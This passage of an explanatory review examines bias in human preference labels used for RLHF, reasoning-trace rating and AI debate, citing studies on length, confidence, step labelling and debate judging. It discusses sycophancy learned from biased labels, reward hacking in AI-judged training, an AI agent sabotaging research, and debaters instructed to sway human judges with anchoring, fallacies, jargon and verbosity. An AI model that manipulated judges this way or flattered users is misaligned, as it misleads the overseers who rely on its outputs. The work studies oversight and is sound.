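# Annotator bias in human preference labels for AI reasoning and multi-agent debate

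## How debate outputs become preference labels

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A rater reads a language model's two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and training uses large numbers of them. Annotator bias is systematic error in these choices. Raters may prefer the answer that is longer, that they read first, that sounds confident or that matches what they already believed. A model trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

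Raters now read reasoning traces and debate transcripts as well as short answers. A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and a debate transcript records several models arguing over a question before anyone judges the result. Both give raters more to check, but also more that could sway them. No published study appears to follow human labels on debates through to the trained model and the range of answers it can still give. Researchers have measured the stages of this process separately, using labels from people for some and labels from language models, votes or answer keys for others, so any account of the whole process rests partly on inference.

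### One question, from prompt to label

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a math problem to illustrate a debate between copies of one language model, called agents. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

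Each agent first answered alone. Agent 1 set up the algebra wrongly, tried a few values and arrived at 225. Agent 2 arrived at 595. Each then received the first-round solutions and an instruction to update its response. Agent 1 accepted the count of 140 rubies but subtracted 35 a second time when it worked out the emeralds, which gave 560. In the third round it dropped the extra subtraction and agreed on 595.

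Du and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the answer. To get a preference label from the exchange, a developer would show a rater two of the outputs side by side, such as the trace that ends in 560 and the trace that ends in 595, and ask which is better. The rater may answer on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often keep only the direction of the choice for training, recorded as a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one.

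Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, so it may not be correct. A rater shown two wrong answers, 225 and 560, would still choose one. The rater would also have to choose if both outputs reached 595, for instance between Agent 2's full working and Agent 1's last message, which mostly declares agreement with a peer. In that case the rater can't decide on the arithmetic and has to judge by explanation and style.

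These labels feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert breaks into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
3. The model in training, known as the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for drifting from its starting point, limits how far this goes.

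In the third step, the reward model scores answers without the rater, based on choices people made about other answers. No person may ever read the answers it scores. Some methods use fewer steps. Direct preference optimization, which Song (2026) reviews among other methods in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model, but it depends just as much on the raters' choices.

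### Two procedures called debate

The gem problem was answered using cooperative multi-agent debate, in which several models answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. No model is assigned a side or declared the winner, and the process usually ends in a vote or a consensus. An older proposal with the same name works quite differently.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each agent only for winning.

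The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An agent defending a total of 560 gems has to defend a count of 245 emeralds at some point, and its opponent need only point out that twice 140 is 280. The judge then checks one multiplication instead of the whole solution. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their experiment did not test it on people, because the judge was an image classifier given a handful of pixels from handwritten digits.

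A debate verdict is close to a preference label because it ranks one side above the other for the same question. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed training a reward model on human verdicts to judge most of the debates. The debates take place during training, and once the system is in use, an agent can simply state its answer.

Cooperative debate began as a way to get better answers, and the evidence for it measures accuracy against answer keys. With three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues measured 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that did not debate and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, the gap between debate and voting was narrower, 85.0% to 81.0%, with margins of error of nearly four points on each. Later work attributes more of the gain to voting. *Hear Both Sides* (2026)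 starts from Choi and colleagues' observation that majority voting alone can match a full debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a formal analysis in which the agents' mean accuracy across rounds is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Under this analysis, another round of debate changes individual answers without improving them on average.

Du and colleagues also found that the agents were "agreeable" and gave way easily, and suggested that instruction tuning or RLHF might be the reason. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. If they are right about the cause, human preference labels have shaped these debates before any rater sees one.

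Experiments on adversarial debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time and described the set-up as a worst case of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, a non-expert has to assess one source that knows more and may be unreliable. But the consultant is told to mislead in half the cases, whereas a model under RLHF might only gradually learn to sound right. Debate that outperforms this kind of consultancy has therefore outperformed a deliberately bad baseline. Some later experiments use open consultancy, in which the model defends whatever answer it chose itself.

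### What the rater sees

The same debate can reach a rater in several forms, and each leaves something out.

If raters see only the final answers to the gem problem, they see 560 and 595 and must either do the calculation themselves or guess. They can't tell whether a correct answer came from luck or sound reasoning, though they have little to distract them from the number.

Reasoning traces let the rater find the line where 35 is subtracted twice. They also expose the rater to features that can be mistaken for quality, such as length, layout and a confident tone, and they omit other agents' objections.

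A judge who reads the full transcript can see the objections but may still lack the facts. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges never saw the short story under dispute. They read the arguments alongside short verified quotations, which together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round, so it matters a great deal who picks the quotations. In Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, the judge was a small neural network standing in for a person, fitted to preference labels on treatment decisions for patients with sepsis. It received only the few items of evidence that two debating agents had selected from a patient record with 44 features.

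Transcripts also differ in whether the judge took part. In some of the human tests in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge could question the speakers. In others, the judge read a finished exchange. For consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in that exchange, so the human judge could not get answers to their own.

The agents' vote is the most compressed way to display a debate. A tally such as "Two agents say 595, one says 560" leaves out every reason and doesn't show whether the two agents reached 595 separately or one copied the other. After a round of cooperative debate, the agents' answers are no longer independent. *Hear Both Sides* puts the previous round's majority answer at the top of each agent's prompt, as an anchor for consensus. That experiment shows the vote to models, so it doesn't measure how far a displayed vote would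 sway a human rater.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared several ways of presenting answers to LLM judges that were weaker than the models they judged. The answers were to code and logic problems that a program could check. A judge saw a proposed answer alone, with its author's defence (open consultancy), or with both the defence and a critic's comments. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic to open consultancy helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, with a gain of 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. In those three pairings, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

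The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing. Five pairings is a small sample, and people may read a transcript differently than a small model does, but the result gives some reason to think that a longer transcript is not necessarily a better basis for a label.

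### Where labels come from

A pair of outputs can get its label from a person, an LLM judge, a vote among agents or an answer key. For the gem problem, a rater could read both traces and pick one, or an LLM judge could compare them using written instructions. A vote would favor the traces that reach the answer most agents gave. With an answer key, a program would mark the output that matches the key's answer, 595, as chosen.

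When there is no answer key, the substitute that takes the least work is a majority vote among the agents. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran three copies of a small model through two rounds of debate, then trained the model to prefer traces that ended in the majority answer over traces that ended in a different one. They used no human labels or answer keys in training. The method works as long as the majority is usually right, and the researchers report gains in accuracy. But if two of three agents had settled on the wrong answer, 560, the correct trace would have been labeled as the rejected one.

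For problems with checkable results, such as maths and code, answer keys and automatic tests now provide the reward for a separate stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer in 2026 has little reason to pay someone to check these results. Research on judges still often uses maths because the answer key lets experimenters count a judge's mistakes.

For everything else, the main choice is between people and LLM judges, and the judges are far cheaper. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs under a cent. Song describes a general shift in research from human raters to LLM judges, partly because people often disagree about complex reasoning and code. LLM judges are also biased, towards longer answers, the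 first option and outputs from their own model family. Some pipelines try to make their judgements more reliable by having several judges debate the label, so cooperative debate produces both the outputs and their labels.

People still do some of the labelling. Lambert reports that frontier companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that developers need people for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the correct answers in benchmarks. Some recipes send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Professional workforces do much of the human labelling, and chat products collect some labels from ordinary users. The mix of human and model labels behind the latest models is not public, so claims about how much human bias reaches them are hard to check from outside.

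*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post of August 2026 by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes training in which one model solves a maths problem, a second attacks the solution, and an LLM judge reads the full transcript and decides whether the solution is right. That decision is the reward, and in their tests it misled training less than an LLM judge without a debate did. Their best guess is that LLM judges will supply more of the training signal in future, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in time. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure. If they are right, fewer individual choices by raters will enter training directly, but an auditor who is easily impressed by a long, confident transcript could still approve a bad procedure.

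### Bias and noise

The damage from a rater's errors depends on whether other raters make the same ones. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of picking the wrong output, the majority of five votes is wrong about 16% of the time. With 500 votes, the expected split is 350 to 150, and the chance of a wrong majority is negligible. Error that averages out in this way is called noise.

Suppose instead that every rater always picks the longer answer, and that the longer answer is worse in 30% of pairs. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but whenever the longer answer is worse, all of them pick it, whether there are five raters or 500.

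| Votes per pair | Wrong majority, random errors | Wrong majority, shared taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% |
| 500 | practically 0% | 30% |

Adding more votes does not correct the mistakes in the second group of labels and only makes them look unanimous. These mistakes are bias, and a developer who treats agreement among raters as a sign of quality would trust those labels most. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while labels from models are the reverse. Human data is low in bias only relative to model labels, and Lambert's book also lists known biases in human preference data, including preferences for wordy answers and for answers that agree with the user.

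Data from real raters show how hard it is to separate random error from shared bias. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid raters compared summaries of online posts, and any two of them agreed 72% of the time. Where enough raters had judged the same pair, taking the most common label of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the error was random. If the raters' errors had been independent and the researchers' labels always correct, agreement would have risen to about 81%. But the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on the subset they labelled most, and that alone could account for most of the shortfall. A bias that raters and researchers shared would not show up in these figures, because it would count as agreement.

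The project still usually collected only one label per pair, so that the same effort covered more pairs. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were still worth keeping. Noise can average out when a reward model trains on many pairs, but the model can learn a consistent preference for length.

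## What raters respond to in a single answer or reasoning trace

Checking an answer takes time, and often knowledge that the rater doesn't have. Most raters couldn't check answers about how two drugs interact, even if they had an hour. But anyone can quickly see which answer is longer, which has headings and which is worded more confidently. A cue is a visible feature that a rater uses as a stand-in for quality.

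Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, explain the habit with the lens model, a theory from the psychology of judgment. Readers can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from features that tend to accompany it. This is often sensible, but it fails when the feature and the quality don't occur together. Research on fluency also finds that easy-to-read text makes a better impression, whatever its content.

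Paid raters also have a reason to hurry. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue that raters take shortcuts by relying on surface properties instead of those that take effort to check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their crowd raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is obvious from reading it, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters' impressions of one quality also affected their ratings of others. When an answer was paired with the wrong question, raters marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

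### Length and layout

Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to find out which features of an answer people reward. Crowdworkers in 35 countries each held a few short conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

Comparing answers within a conversation holds the person and the prompt constant. The researchers also adjusted for the model that wrote each answer, the answer's position on the screen and the other features they measured. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI with 2.14 fewer. Closeness to the topic of the prompt, which a rater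 ought to reward, was associated with 3.69 more. The median answer had 57 words, so these figures are weak evidence about traces that run to several pages.

The participants did not intend to reward length. In a survey beforehand, which did not include length, they rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. But they perceived longer answers as more factual. How factual they found an answer had almost no relation to its density of numbers and names, a rough measure of its information.

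These preferences decide few choices on their own. In later turns, participants rated two answers sampled from the same model, and the weights from the first turn predicted the preferred one in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The weight on length was smaller in those pairs, at 1.84 points. In the first turn, the model's identity and the screen position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve text features raised that to 25.6%. Cues like these seem to have a slight influence, mainly in close calls. But a reward model trains on many close calls, so a small preference that many raters share can still matter.

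The weight participants placed on length varied, with a standard deviation about three-quarters of the average weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in eleven would favour shorter answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

A longer answer often contains more, such as a second reason, a caveat or a worked example, so a rater who prefers it may be right. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out because their data are observational and no one independently checked whether the answers were correct.

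Separating the two explanations requires two answers to the same question that differ only in word count. They must make the same claims in the same order and match in correctness, layout and tone. For the gem problem, one trace could reach 595 in four lines, and the other could take the same four steps but restate each one before moving on. The restatements add no information, so a consistent preference for the longer trace would be a preference for length itself. Half the raters should see the pair in the opposite order. To measure how much correctness affects preferences, a second kind of pair should match in length but have an error planted in one answer.

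*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) came fairly close to this design. GPT-4 wrote answers to 40 everyday questions at about 100 or 50 words, some correct and some with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers edited them by hand. A crowd of 377 raters judged 5,280 pairings, with every pair in both orders. Twenty experts with master's degrees judged a sample of 200. The researchers reported Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which convert into the expected shares of wins below, with a tie counting as half a win.

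| Comparison | First answer's expected share, crowd | First answer's expected share, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, 100 words, against several major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 50 words, against several major errors, 100 words | 42% | 69% |

Crowd raters marked a correct answer down more when it was cut to half its length than when it was filled with major errors. One of the flawed answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Experts marked answers down much more for such errors, but their figures are rough because they come from 200 judgments spread over twelve kinds of answer.

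The first row can't settle the objection, because a correct 50-word answer probably leaves out something that the 100-word version includes. The result in the last row is harder to justify, since the extra words included major errors, but it may reflect a failure to check facts as much as a preference for length.

Chen and colleagues studied ordinary answers from 21 models, rather than answers one model wrote to specification, and still found an association between length and preference. However, they had less control over correctness and content. Neither study compared answers that differed only in length, so the evidence that people prefer longer answers is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much of that preference is a mistake.

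### Confident wording and agreement

Hosking and colleagues tested how an answer's confidence affects raters by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd raters marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd marked more in the cautious ones. A separate group's ratings of assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with ratings of overall quality, although better answers may also seem more assertive.

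The hidden instructions changed more than the tone, as cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by taking finished reasoning traces and changing only the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 online participants read one trace about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Of those who read a hedged trace, 50.4% reported an error in it, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording.

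Those averages appear to include traces with no errors, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to find fault but did not increase their reported trust, which was 2.70 out of 7 for both neutral and confident traces. This narrows the older finding. Neither experiment on tone collected preference labels, so it remains an inference that confident wording wins side-by-side comparisons because people find less fault with it.

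Agreement with the rater is more directly linked to preference labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Training can turn that preference into sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they already think.

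Later human data complicate the earlier findings but don't overturn them. In PRISM, an answer's similarity to the participant's self-description had no measurable weight in the later turns. But that similarity came from a language model's comparison of the two texts, and an answer can share a person's vocabulary while disagreeing with them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants who agreed with the verdict also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.82) and fewer errors (−0.29). Agreement may have reduced scrutiny, but spotting an error could just as well have lowered agreement, and the researchers say their findings don't show that agreement causes inattention.

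### Labelling the steps of a trace

A preference label on a whole reasoning trace doesn't show where the trace went wrong. Developers can instead ask raters to mark each step as right or wrong, or to identify the first wrong step. OpenAI's PRM800K (2023), the best-known early collection of such labels, contains about 800,000 human labels on steps in a model's maths solutions.

The quality of step labels is limited by how well raters can agree on them. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), experts annotated traces containing a model's genuine mistakes in physics problems. On a set of 18 traces, pairs of experts agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% counting steps one apart as a match.

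In the gem problem, competent raters could mark different steps as the error. One might mark the line where Agent 1 decides to subtract 35 again, and another the next line, where the wrong number of emeralds first appears. Both would have found the same mistake, but a dataset of step labels would record a disagreement.

Several other projects from 2026 report much better agreement, on easier or more heavily filtered material:

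- In *GRACE* (2026), trained raters reached 0.82 on a chance-corrected scale. They decided whether each step was faithful to a source text in front of them, after setting aside traces they considered unsuitable.
- Two human reviewers in *AudioProcessBench* (2026) agreed on the position of errors over 95% of the time. They were checking traces on which two LLM labellers had already agreed about every step.
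- For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three raters picked the step that caused an AI agent's task to fail, and agreement on one set of tasks came to 0.91. The researchers calculated it after dropping every case in which no two raters had picked the same step.

All of these figures are accurate, but the last two cover only the cases that remained after the hard ones were removed. A developer who collects step labels on ordinary traces should probably expect a result closer to the physicists', although that sample was small.

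People read reasoning traces differently. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants said they started with the model's plan, and others with its key assumptions or with passages where it repeated itself. Several found long traces overwhelming. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance, even though the traces averaged fewer than four steps.

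Step labels catch reasoning errors that answer keys miss. In the physics set, 24 of the 154 traces that reached a correct answer contained a reasoning error, and grading by answer key would pass all 154.

### Whether people catch a wrong step

In the same study, Lim and colleagues tested whether the layout of a trace helps people check it. GPT-5 solved short problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller sub-problems. The researchers planted one error in some of the traces and left the others correct. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, then looked for errors.

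With plain step-by-step traces, participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed traces and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct ones. With a plan followed by its execution, they found the error 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet the planned format received the most votes for overall favourite. A rater choosing between two traces might therefore prefer the layout that makes errors harder to find.

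The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. The planned format won by 13 votes to 11, and each detection rate is based on fewer than 50 judgments. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could have revealed the error in a flawed one. The experiment does show that people can find a single planted error in a short trace when asked to look for it, but raters who only have to pick the better of two traces have less reason to look.

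Raters also notice some kinds of error more often than others. Park and colleagues planted three kinds in their moral reasoning traces, and participants noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of clean traces, so some of those detections were probably luck. A missing premise is harder to spot than a contradiction because there is no visible error to point to and the text still reads smoothly. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

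Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a clean trace (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7). Those who caught an error rated their trust at 1.99. When GPT-5.2 judged ordinary traces from six models, it found omissions more often than the other two kinds of error. Omissions, which people are worst at noticing, may therefore also be the errors they encounter most, at least in this kind of task.

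None of these human experiments varied only the fluency of the steps. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did so with LLM judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They inserted true but irrelevant facts to break up the flow of the traces, and nearly all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong.

Showing the reasoning trace had opposite effects on weak and strong model judges. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct according to the answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small model, approved 57.8% of all the answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's approval rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it saw the reasoning, and it rejected more wrong answers but also more correct ones. These labels came from models, so human novices and experts may not differ in the same way.

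Human readers and LLM judges can differ widely in how often they prefer fiction written by reasoning models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven human readers and a panel of LLM judges compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained for extended reasoning and one from a model that was not. The readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes and barely agreed with one another (0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance). The LLM panel preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs.

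### Changes within one rater

The same person can judge differently at different times. In the PRISM data, the weight people gave to most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of this variation came from the prompts, since people gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. The data can't show how a rater's judgments change over a full working day, because the median person had six conversations.

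Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could change what raters reward. Some raters read prompts about abuse, self-harm or violence, and may do so under time pressure with little support. They hypothesize that these raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice.

The mathematics of the proposal is simple. Suppose that raters in an ordinary state prefer one answer with probability p₀, that a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and that strain changes their probability by δ. The preference in the pooled data is then

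p₀ + fδ

If strain affects a fifth of the labels and shifts those choices by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Like any bias, the shift would remain after averaging.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. In the researchers' example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. Together they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

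These values are all illustrative, and the calculation does not establish whether such a shift exists. The evidence that the work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers report no measurements of preference raters under strain.

They propose an audit instead. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness and much less on neutral ones. The drift would also have to persist after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions to raters. Outsiders can test parts of this on public models, but tracking individual raters' preferences requires records of who labelled what and when, which usually stay with the companies that collect the labels.

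## How wording and speaking order sway people who judge debates

A rater who reads a single reasoning trace has to find the faulty step alone. In adversarial debate, an opponent wins by pointing it out. An answer's length and confidence should then sway the judge less, because the judge also reads what is wrong with it. This assumes, as the 2018 proposal for debate did, that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

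### Why a false claim should lose

Irving and colleagues give an example of a lie that is easy to expose. Suppose an agent, Alice, gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until, after about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge could not have counted all the primes, but can add the counts and check whether one number is prime.

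If lies are generally this easy to expose, Irving and colleagues hope that training will settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing strategy, and at which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Their mathematical argument uses an algorithm as the judge, but a human judge may also respond to phrasing. If the judge favours technical vocabulary, training would still push the agents towards a winning strategy, though not necessarily an honest one.

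Recent proposals still rely on the premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage the work. One of its four main claims is that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments on human judges. They proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge, because models could not yet debate in ordinary language. They expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A careful judge could reach answers beyond their own ability, but debates might become even more prejudiced if the judge welcomed arguments for a prejudice. In one informal trial on theoretical computer science, a layperson who had been present throughout sided with the lying expert. The layperson had misunderstood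 the question, and the honest expert never realised.

They also set conditions for a useful test. The experimenters need to know the right answer but the judge must not, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge needs some facts to check. The test should also show whether the winning strategy is honest, and a win for honest debaters over unpractised liars would not be enough to show this.

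### The detective-story experiment

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of an argument changes who wins a debate. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one LLM accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. Each side spoke three times, giving an account of events, an argument and a rebuttal.

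The researchers then altered one side's wording in one of four ways:

- Anchoring relies on people's tendency to give too much weight to the information they receive first.
- Overlooked fallacies are flawed arguments that people may accept as valid, such as a choice between two options when there are more.
- Jargon is technical or legal-sounding vocabulary that adds no information but may make a speaker seem more expert.
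- Verbosity is extra length, which people may take for thoroughness.

Each alteration was given to the debater accusing the culprit in some debates and to the debater accusing the innocent suspect in others, with two versions of each. One unaltered debate per story brought the total to 68. This design separates the effect of wording from that of being right, because a tactic that only helped the truth would not also help the debater accusing the innocent suspect.

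The researchers recruited people online as judges and analysed the verdicts of 369. Each judge read one debate, without seeing the story it was about, and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. Judges were paid $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

### How far the wording moved verdicts

Across all four tactics, the altered wording shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

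To get this figure, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability p that a participant sides with the first speaker:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

Here X is 1 if the first speaker had the altered wording, −1 if the second speaker had it, and 0 if neither did. The fitted values were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. With these values, 69.3% of participants would side with the first speaker when that speaker had the altered wording, and 52.0% would when the opponent had it. The reported shift is half the difference between these percentages.

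In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of participants sided with the first speaker, compared with 66.9% when the first speaker used a tactic and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Relative to plain wording, the tactics gained the first speaker nothing and the second speaker 21 points. The difference between the speakers' gains may be due to chance, because only 72 people read an unaltered debate, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way. The 8.6 points describe the difference between using a tactic and facing one, so they don't reliably estimate how much a debater gains by using a tactic instead of plain wording.

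| Altered wording | Participants | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% interval | Participants who identified the altered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Overlooked fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

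No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Verbosity came closest, but the differences among the four tactics could easily be due to chance. The verbose speeches also contained another supporting reason, so some participants may have responded to that reason rather than to the length. Studies of single answers also struggle to separate length from content.

The researchers also screened the altered debates before any person read them. Six LLM judges gave verdicts on each debate, and the researchers kept it only if the new wording moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a replacement. The result therefore applies to wording that had already swayed a model, and randomly chosen jargon might have less effect. But training a policy selects much more heavily for whatever wins. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use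 these tactics, so the experiment can't show how often training would produce them.

A more serious limitation for testing the premise is that the opponent could not respond to the tactics. The researchers rewrote the altered side's arguments and rebuttals but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so an opponent facing a fallacy was still answering the plain version of the argument. Irving and Askell had included "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" among the moves open to a debater, but nobody in these debates could do that. The experiment is good evidence that people don't discount such tactics unaided, but it doesn't show whether a live opponent could persuade them to. It also included no debates in which both sides used a tactic, although two copies of one model might well learn the same habits.

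The debates were also very hard to judge. By the reported figures, about 51% of participants named the culprit, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had no story to consult and no simple check like the single multiplication that settles the gem problem. Wording probably has more influence when the content doesn't make clear who is right, so the shift could be smaller in a debate with a decisive fact that the judge can check. But debate is meant for difficult questions, which may not have such a fact.

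### Noticing the tactic

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased, meaning that its style, presentation or reasoning might sway a judge. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly identified the altered side, and 11% identified the tactic.

Participants who identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the tactic may have helped them resist it. But participants were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so rejecting a side may have made them more inclined to call it biased. Those who identified the altered side were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). The altered side accused the culprit in about half the debates, so distrusting it led people away from the right answer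 as often as towards it.

Familiarity with the tactic had no measurable relation to resisting it. Participants who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. Participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. These results give developers no reason to expect better labels from keeping only the confident verdicts, or only those from self-described experts.

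Of the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but most of that difference comes from one story. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the decisive clue is the marks that a guest's pointed heels left in the carpet. Participants who cited physical evidence there were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, participants who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (12 of 19 were right, compared with 31 of 41). In the remaining two stories, hardly anyone mentioned it.

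Relying on physical evidence helped people when a physical clue held the answer. It did not protect them from the effect of wording, since 31 of the 45 people who relied on it in altered debates sided with the speaker whose wording had been altered. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but these figures don't show that checklists would work.

### Debaters that argue against their own answer

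The detective-story debaters argued for whichever suspect the researchers assigned them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a debater can argue for a false answer without lying. If it would have given that answer anyway, it isn't hiding a different belief, and it may defend the answer just as well as its opponent defends the true one.

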